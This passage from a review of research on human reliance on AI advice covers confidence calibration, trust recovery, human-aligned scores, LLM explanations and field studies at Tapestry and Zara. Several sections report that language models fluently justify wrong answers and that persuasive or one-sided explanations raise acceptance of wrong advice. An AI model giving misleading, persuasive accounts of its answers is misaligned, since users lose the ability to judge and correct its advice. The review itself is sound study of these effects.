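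| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the study, people shown confidence scores that were too high or too low did as well as those shown calibrated scores. People using an overconfident AI, for example, had learned that it was probably wrong when its score was 60%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that it is right:

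$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to differences in the score. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ accepts the score as stated. A person with a negative $w$ treats higher confidence as a sign that the AI is wrong.

After each trial, the person compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both values:

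$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustments. On average, participants started with a $b$ of about 0.60 and a $w$ of about 0.69. Suppose a participant with these starting values sees an overconfident AI answer with 90% confidence. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the right side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to a perceived chance of 89%.

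The AI turns out to be wrong, so $g - v$ is −0.89. After mistakes by the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust ($b$) and 0.05 for sensitivity ($w$). Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and sensitivity to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the participant will estimate its chance of being right at 82%. She will read a score of 50% as 55%, down from 65% before the mistake.

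After 50 trials, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, so people treated a stated 50% as a 13% chance of being right. However, their sensitivity to differences in its confidence score had risen to nearly 3.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% of people in the other groups. The people who did poorly with the reversed score had an estimated sensitivity ($w$) close to zero, so they seem to have stopped using the score rather than kept treating high confidence as a good sign. Those who learned to use it reached an average $w$ of −2.15.

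The experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, far better than language models' scores do on factual questions. Participants also learned the outcome at once, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. And participants had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

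### Recovery after confident mistakes

In the dot experiment, the AI's confidence was misleading in the same way throughout. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when a usually helpful score is briefly misleading. Participants played 60 rounds of a betting game. In each round, they saw an invented question with an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether they had won.

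One group had a helpful confidence score throughout. A second group had 10 normal rounds, then 5 in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more normal rounds. The second group bet about 5 cents a round and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead of confident mistakes. This reduced bets less than confident mistakes did, but reduced earnings almost as much. After those five rounds, participants earned about 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 in the group that saw confident mistakes and 5.2 in the group that saw neither.

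People's judgment recovered faster than their willingness to bet. In the last 20 rounds, those who had seen five confident mistakes judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost the same as the 92% in the group that hadn't, but they bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 in the other group. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, people bet less on both kinds of question, though the drop was larger for the kind it had got wrong.

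Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants were betting on their own judgment of whether the AI was right. Someone certain it was wrong therefore had reason to bet the full 10 cents. A low bet means the person was unsure whether the AI was right, which isn't quite the same as distrusting it.

The design may also have slowed recovery. In the normal rounds the AI's confidence never exceeded 85%, so a participant who had seen it fail at 95% never saw it succeed at that level. The score in those rounds also understated the AI's accuracy, although the researchers call it calibrated. The AI was right 70% of the time, but the ranges they used give an average confidence of about 57%.

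People can quickly learn what a score means if they get immediate feedback, as the dot experiment took about 9 minutes and the betting game about 7. In the city experiment, however, an explicit warning and 10 practice rounds with feedback made people more suspicious but no more accurate. Ten rounds may have been too few for them to learn how far to adjust the scores.

### When people and AI find the same cases hard

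A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still fail to improve decisions. Suppose an AI reads 100 chest scans. It correctly reads 63 of the 70 it is highly confident about and 15 of the 30 it is unsure about. A doctor who always follows it will be right 78 times. If she instead uses her own judgment on the 30 doubtful scans, her reliance will match the AI's accuracy much better. But if those scans are blurred and she also reads only 15 correctly, her total will still be 78. If she can read 21 correctly, her total will rise to 84.

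Accuracy did not improve in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They say a likely reason is that people and the AI tended to go wrong on the same cases, so participants who rejected a doubtful prediction had nothing better to replace it with. They argue that to make up for the AI's errors, a person needs enough knowledge that the AI lacks. Predicting a stranger's income from a few facts gives people little opportunity to use such knowledge.

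On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated AI's answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, because if the chance were lower, the AI would give the other answer. Rejecting its advice can therefore improve accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time on the cases where the AI is least confident.

### When the score conflicts with the user's own confidence

A doctor usually has her own opinion as well as the AI's score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that in some situations no sensible-looking way of combining the opinion and the score gives the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

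They use "sensible-looking" to mean monotone. Under a monotone rule, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia at a given level of her own suspicion and a given AI score also diagnoses it when either is higher and the other is no lower. The following example of 200 patients shows how such a rule can fail. The score is the AI's estimate of the chance of pneumonia.

| Doctor's own suspicion | AI's score | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Best diagnosis |
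|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50 | 30 (60%) | Pneumonia |
| Low | 60% | 50 | 15 (30%) | No pneumonia |
| High | 40% | 50 | 10 (20%) | No pneumonia |
| High | 60% | 50 | 45 (90%) | Pneumonia |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients it scores at 40% have pneumonia, as do 60 of the 100 it scores at 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since the pneumonia rate is 55% among patients she suspects of having it and 45% among the others. But among the patients she doesn't suspect, those with the higher AI score are less likely to have pneumonia.

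The best possible diagnoses are right for 150 patients, or 75%, but the doctor would have to diagnose pneumonia when her own suspicion and the AI's score are both low, and rule it out when the score rises. The best monotone rule is to diagnose pneumonia only when both are high, which is right for 140 patients, or 70%. This can happen because the doctor's opinion depends on information the AI doesn't have, such as how the patient looked.

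Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned with the user if this never happens. With $h$ for the user's own confidence, $b$ for the AI's and $Y = 1$ for pneumonia, perfect alignment means that:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

If a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none, the best monotone rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$ points per decision, where $\alpha$ is the largest violation. In the example, the largest violation is 0.4, the difference between the 60% in the first row and the 20% in the third. The limit is then one point, the most any rule could lose, while the actual loss is 0.05. The guarantee is useful only for scores that are already nearly aligned.

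A developer can align a score by calibrating it separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show 60%, 30%, 20% and 90% for the four rows, and the doctor could reach 75% accuracy by diagnosing pneumonia whenever the score is above 50%. But the AI would need her opinion before calculating the score. The score would then already include that opinion, so she would have to follow it without giving her own view extra weight.

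### Testing alignment with a card game

The 2023 paper compared four tasks in existing data from 471 people, including recognising cities and guessing incomes. People assisted by an AI did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where alignment was closest. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment, reported in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They gave their confidence, saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red, and could then change their guess. Each person played 24 rounds.

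Three groups of about 100 people each used the same calibrated AI. The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards participants saw. One group saw a random selection. Another saw a selection that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's estimate. The third saw a selection that shifted the share of red cards from its true value towards the AI's estimate, which produced the worst alignment. When participants first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

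This fits the theory, but another explanation is at least as convincing. In the worst-aligned group, the cards misled people in the same direction as the AI, so the AI made the same mistakes as they did and could not correct them. The researchers' calculations support this explanation. The best accuracy that a monotone rule could achieve hardly differed between groups, so the limit in their theorem cannot account for much of the gap.

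A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with realigned AI scores. The researchers used data from another 302 people to realign the scores for each level of participants' first confidence. This raised the share of good final guesses by about 2 percentage points, though the evidence was strong only when the first guess was good and weak when it was poor. The researchers suggest that more calibration data might improve the result, but so far the measured benefit of changing only the score is small.

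Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how many points a learner loses while learning the best rule, with and without alignment. Suppose a doctor distinguishes 4 levels of suspicion and the AI gives 11 possible scores. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right decision for each of the 44 combinations, but with perfect alignment she needs only 4 cut-offs, such as "if I think pneumonia is unlikely, diagnose it only when the AI's score is above 70%".

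Over $T$ cases, the expected loss without alignment can grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{44\,T}$. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep it to the order of $\sqrt{4\,T\log T}$, however many different scores the AI gives. In data from two earlier studies, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could still learn with smaller losses when alignment was only approximate. These results concern algorithms, and no experiment has yet shown that people learn faster with an aligned score. They also require the learner to find out the true answer after every decision, but a doctor who sends a patient home without treatment may never find out.

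## Do explanations make trust more accurate or only higher?

Explanations make trust more accurate if they help users notice when the AI is wrong, but they only raise trust if they make all of its advice more convincing. Zhang and colleagues' early experiment with Shapley explanations was too small to show which happens. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had people make decisions alone, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. People could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change this. Newer studies use explanations that language models write in ordinary prose.

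### What each expectation predicts

The case for explanations is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor may need minutes to search a scan for signs of pneumonia, but if an AI diagnoses pneumonia and its explanation points to a patch on the scan, the doctor may need only seconds to recognise the patch as an old scar. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. They expect explanations to help only rarely, because they think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

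Explanations may mislead users because a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why wrong answers to 12 factual questions were correct, and it produced an explanation for every one. Readers who can't judge an explanation's content may judge it by its fluency or, as Steyvers and colleagues found, its length. Training may also reward persuasive explanations, because developers train chatbots on people's preferences between responses and people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

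Bayes' rule shows when an explanation should change a user's belief. Suppose a doctor checks each explanation against the scan, and it either passes or fails:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and a doctor checks the explanation for each one. If explanations pass her check for 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, a pass raises the chance that a diagnosis is right to 92%, and a failure lowers it to 36%. But if explanations of wrong diagnoses also pass 90% of the time, the chance stays at 80% whether the explanation passes or fails, so any extra trust she gains from reading it is unwarranted.

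| If explanations mainly | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Help people check | People follow it more | People follow it less |
| Persuade | People follow it more | People follow it more |

People should follow right advice more often whether explanations make trust more accurate or only higher, so researchers have to look at wrong advice to tell which is happening. Explanations can also make trust both higher and more accurate. People may then follow wrong advice more often but still get better at telling it from right advice.

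### More persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive wording changes decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. For each case, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation, while others got one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of the eight combinations of task and advice had 40 participants. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

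Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four types of advice. After adjusting for the task, the type of advice accounted for about 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy (partial eta squared = 0.009, p = 0.44).

Reliance, the share of cases in which participants chose the AI's answer, did differ between conditions (partial eta squared = 0.03, p = 0.03). It was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The reported test statistic implies a moderate difference of about 0.45 between-participant standard deviations. The increase with persuasive explanations was borderline significant, and reliance seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising with persuasiveness. They suggest that people did not find the extreme versions convincing, and they found exaggerated and manipulative language in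 those versions when they analyzed the text.

The researchers planned these analyses in advance, but their comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory. In all groups, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. We would expect this if explanations work by persuading people, but a study designed to test the result needs to confirm it.

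Unchanged accuracy would be weak evidence on its own. If participants followed this AI 5 percentage points more often in every case, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

Two other exploratory results count against persuasive wording. People took longer to decide after reading extremely persuasive explanations. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw predictions alone or neutral explanations, compared with 23% in the two persuasive conditions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

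### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and source links. Their 308 participants in the United States answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and saw a response to each from "Theta", an invented AI. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three source links. Participants got no feedback and did not know that Theta was right only half the time.

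| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%, averaged over responses with and without sources. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. So explanations mostly made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell the difference.

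Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants saw Theta's response before answering, so many may have agreed with a wrong answer they would have given anyway.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked on every question that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click, and about 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from clickers being more careful.

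The links in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their answers. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so bad links could raise the trust of people who never open them.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at roughly half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference.

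### Reasons for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who would struggle to find the answers themselves. High-school graduates saw a language model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

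The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other four also saw the model's full reasoning (the text it generated before answering), a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing for the answer, or an explanation arguing both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers a user accepts as right that are actually wrong.

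| What users saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was larger in every group given an explanation than in the group without one, and it was just as large with the full reasoning as with reasons for and against. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that only reasons for and against genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasons for and against did reduce acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 points.

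The researchers also say that reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but false trust as they define it was highest with no explanation. They attribute this to users knowing too little to judge an answer without an explanation. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points and acceptance of right answers by 14.

All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, which gives each acceptance rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or more if the same person's judgments tend to be alike. The experiment is too small to rank the four kinds of explanation.

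False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI were right 90% of the time and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this study, false trust would be 8% with one-sided reasons and 7% with reasons for and against. At that accuracy, one-sided reasons would lead to more correct judgments overall. The two kinds of explanation would lead to equally many correct judgments if the AI were right about 64% of the time.

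In Kim and colleagues' study, people gave slightly more correct answers when they saw sources alone than when they saw sources with an explanation. Adding the explanation would help if Theta, the AI in the study, were right more than about 57% of the time. That estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each AI answer, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it with more time, or could not. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly, then their false trust.

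| What users saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% / 29% | 47% / 51% | 47% / 54% |
| Reasons for | 77% / 33% | 61% / 37% | 51% / 54% |
| Reasons for and against | 62% / 29% | 64% / 36% | 57% / 46% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79% / 21% | 52% / 45% | 57% / 48% |
| Full reasoning | 64% / 33% | 62% / 41% | 59% / 44% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, plausibly because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. However, the percentages in this column could come from as few as 13 judgments per group.

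One-sided reasons improved judgments by 14 points among people who thought they might solve the problem, but by only 5 points among those who could not. This is consistent with the idea that finding the flaw in an argument takes some knowledge. The full reasoning fits this pattern less well, because it improved judgments by 12 points even among people who could not solve the problem. They may have noticed warning signs, such as reversals in the model's reasoning, without following the mathematics.

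Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, without any record of the first model's reasoning. As with the clarity scales, a good rating showed that people liked the explanation but didn't show whether it described what the model had done.

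### Evidence that users can see

An explanation may be easier to check if it points to something the user can see. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. Teams switched from wrong answers to right ones 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question.

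The researchers did not randomly assign explanations and warn that the result may not be causal. An AI that cites clues may also be right more often, or may cite them mainly on easier questions. Explanations also seem to have played a small part in most decisions. An experienced player coded the recordings and attributed 55% of decisions to revise an answer with AI help to agreement between the AI systems, 35% to players' own knowledge, and 4% to explanations.

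Players sometimes judged explanations by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, some with the help of a language model. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were good predictors of a right answer, but players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only the use of evidence was among the best predictors of both right answers and players' choices. An AI that quotes the question but misunderstands it could therefore still persuade players.

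### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

If explanations tend to raise trust, an AI could offer them only to people who trust it too little, and give reasons for doubt to people who trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

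Doctors' trust ratings predicted whether they would accept the AI's diagnosis in the next case. When the doctor and the AI had first disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% if it was higher.

When trust was below 5, the adaptive system explained why the AI's answer might be right, and when trust was above 8, it explained why the answer might be wrong. At low trust, supporting explanations reduced rejection of right advice by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. At high trust, reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw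 none.

The researchers repeated the test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 laypeople in each group. The results below again cover cases of initial disagreement.

| Measure | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58% | 68% |

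Across all cases with very low or very high trust, the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 17 points to 32. Adaptive explanations therefore seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, as well as moving trust away from the extremes.

Some of the benefit may have come from the delay, because participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because explanations can change people's later trust and therefore which cases count as low or high trust.

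A hospital would also have to measure how much its doctors trusted the AI at each moment. In the experiment, participants reported their trust after every case. The researchers also tried to infer trust from the record of earlier cases, but none of their five methods reliably identified when trust was low or high.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An AI can give the right answer for a reason that is plainly false. For example, it might correctly identify a blue-headed bird as a cerulean warbler but say that the bird has a grey head. An expert who recognises the species can ignore the mistake, but a beginner who compares the explanation with the photo will notice it and may reject the correct identification.

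In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people with varying knowledge of birds to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. The explanations were either written descriptions or sets of similar pictures, and everyone saw both correct and incorrect ones. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which discusses this study, incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

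Faulty explanations of right advice make checking less informative. In the earlier example, explanations passed the doctor's check for 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. If only 50% of explanations for right diagnoses passed, a pass would raise the chance that the diagnosis was right from 80% to just 87%. A failure would still leave a 74% chance that it was right, so the doctor would be mistaken to reject every diagnosis whose explanation failed.

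Wrong explanations can also do harm after people stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) had participants classify buildings by architectural style and found that incorrect explanations damaged their reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task. Participants who had seen these explanations later did worse on their own. A hospital that measured only decisions made with the AI would miss this effect, which matters most for doctors in training.

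The evidence on trust itself is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites some studies in which even incorrect explanations raised trust, and others in which nonsensical or poor explanations lowered it. This may be because people noticed the faults only in the second group.

### Could users check the explanation?

The results above are easier to reconcile when we consider what users could compare an explanation with. The table shows how each kind of help changed how often people accepted right and wrong advice, compared with seeing the answer alone.

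| Study and type of help | What users could check it against | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marusich and colleagues, prose explanation | Facts about the person, but not what those facts predict | Rose | Rose as much or more (exploratory) |
| Kim and colleagues, explanation | Mostly their own general knowledge | +11 points | +5 points |
| Kim and colleagues, sources | Web pages | +6 points | −10 points |
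| Palod and colleagues, reasons for | School science | +14 points | +4 points |
| Palod and colleagues, reasons for and against | School science and the opposing argument | +7 points | −7 points |

Both kinds of help that lowered acceptance of wrong advice gave users something to weigh against the AI's argument. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, by contrast, participants could confirm that an explanation quoted a student's weekly study time correctly, but they could not confirm that this much study was enough to pass. Checking the facts could therefore make the explanation seem reliable without testing the prediction.

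Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied users' familiarity with the material more directly. They showed 96 people explanations of how an AI had classified handwritten numerals, either familiar ones or those of the Kannada script of southern India. Response times and views of how correct and helpful the explanations were differed sharply between the two sets of numerals. This supports the idea that what people know affects how they judge an explanation, but the study did not measure whether people followed the AI.

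However, people may not check an explanation even when they can. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, and people missed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though catching them took only simple arithmetic or careful reading.

Explanations can lower experts' trust without clearly changing what they do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited a language model's answers about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations. The other matched each claim in the answer to evidence in the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The researchers trusted the model significantly less with the second interface, but did not change its text significantly more. Time pressure and a cluttered screen may have discouraged them from editing. The study measured how much text they changed, not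 whether they corrected the right mistakes, so it can't show whether they should have edited more.

The results of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with doctors are also difficult to explain on this account. Supporting explanations helped when the AI gave them only at moments of low trust and did harm when it gave them every time, even though the doctors' medical knowledge made them equally able to judge the explanations in both conditions. The doctors may have read more critically when their trust was low, since a doctor who already distrusts the AI has more reason to examine its argument than one who is ready to agree.

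## What have tests in companies and clinics found?

Unlike most participants in the experiments above, people in companies and clinics make decisions in their own field, and their mistakes cost money or harm patients. But researchers there can rarely change one feature of a system at a time, and they often can't find out whether a particular piece of advice was right.

### An algorithm that employees could understand

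In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied allocators at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of their decisions came with a recommendation from a simple algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with one from a machine learning model that was much harder to understand.

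The allocators accepted the machine learning model's recommendations more often than the simple algorithm's. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, including 10 who made the decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended a surprising number, allocators tried to work out where it had come from, made up a story linking it to the sales figures, and then overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did. They could not troubleshoot the machine learning model in this way. They were also reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

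However, the algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. The machine learning model used 16 weeks of sales instead of three, and it accounted for promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that a promotion was about to start had a good reason to overrule the three-week average, which ignored promotions, but less reason to overrule the model. The two algorithms performed similarly on average, but the simple one may have failed mainly in situations that allocators could recognise. The colleagues' involvement is another possible cause, and DeStefano et al. think it contributed.

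The experiment therefore shows that employees may follow an opaque algorithm more than a transparent one, but it does not show that transparency caused the difference. Tapestry could have tested this by using one model for everyone, showing a random half of the allocators how it worked, and telling a random half of each group that colleagues had helped to build it.

### Feedback that managers could understand

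Information that was easier to understand seems to have made managers at the clothing retailer Zara less likely to overrule pricing software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the software, which recommends prices for Zara's clearance sales. In a 2008 trial in two countries, it had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara let each country's manager overrule the software, but expected them to follow it because their pay depended on revenue. In the winter sales of 2010, managers often overruled it.

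| Manager's decision | Countries where Zara owns the stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Even the 61.0% may overstate the software's influence. Zara did not record what price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation, and at least half of the recommendations were for no change. A manager who ignored the software and left the price unchanged would often have appeared to follow it.

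Before Zara had the software, managers usually cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, and they apparently kept doing so afterward. Each extra week that the stock would take to sell out raised the chance that a manager would override the software's recommended price by about one percentage point. But selling all the stock does not always earn the most, and the software sometimes recommended leaving some unsold.

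Workload also affected how often managers overruled the software. With each additional price to set in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to overrule it, while franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely. The researchers suggest that managers of Zara's own stores simplified the task by returning to their old habits, and that franchise managers left it to the software. As Lee and See noted, workload can affect reliance separately from trust.

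Zara then changed the screen twice. From summer 2011 it showed managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the recommendations. From summer 2012 it also showed each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate among managers of Zara's own stores.

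Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so the researchers had to use the company's own stores as a comparison group. The managers of those stores had asked for the changes and may also have responded to them, in which case the true effect was larger than 9.5 points. But last year's figure gave managers a target to beat as well as a way to understand this year's figure, so the improvement may have come from motivation.

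The effect also varied widely. The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their use of it by 15 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 5. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results from Tapestry and Zara are compatible because the two companies made different things easier to understand. Tapestry's allocators could see how an algorithm worked, which in Lee and See's terms is information about process, and they used that knowledge to dispute its output. Zara's managers learned nothing new about how the software chose prices, but they could better judge how much money their own prices were making, which is information about performance.

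Neither company's override rate shows how many overrides were mistakes. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of software that orders stock for supermarkets, distinguishes between overrides by employees who know something the software doesn't and overrides by employees who don't understand the recommendation. For example, one manager might order extra drinks because she knows about a street festival, and another because the software's order looks too small to him. A log would record both overrides the same way, but only the first manager has improved on the advice.

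### Explanations and dermatologists' trust

In medicine, researchers more often know the right answer, because they can test clinicians on old cases. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, almost all dermatologists, judged whether 15 images showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Most judged the same images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone first, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had found, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and marked where they were.

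| Measure | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
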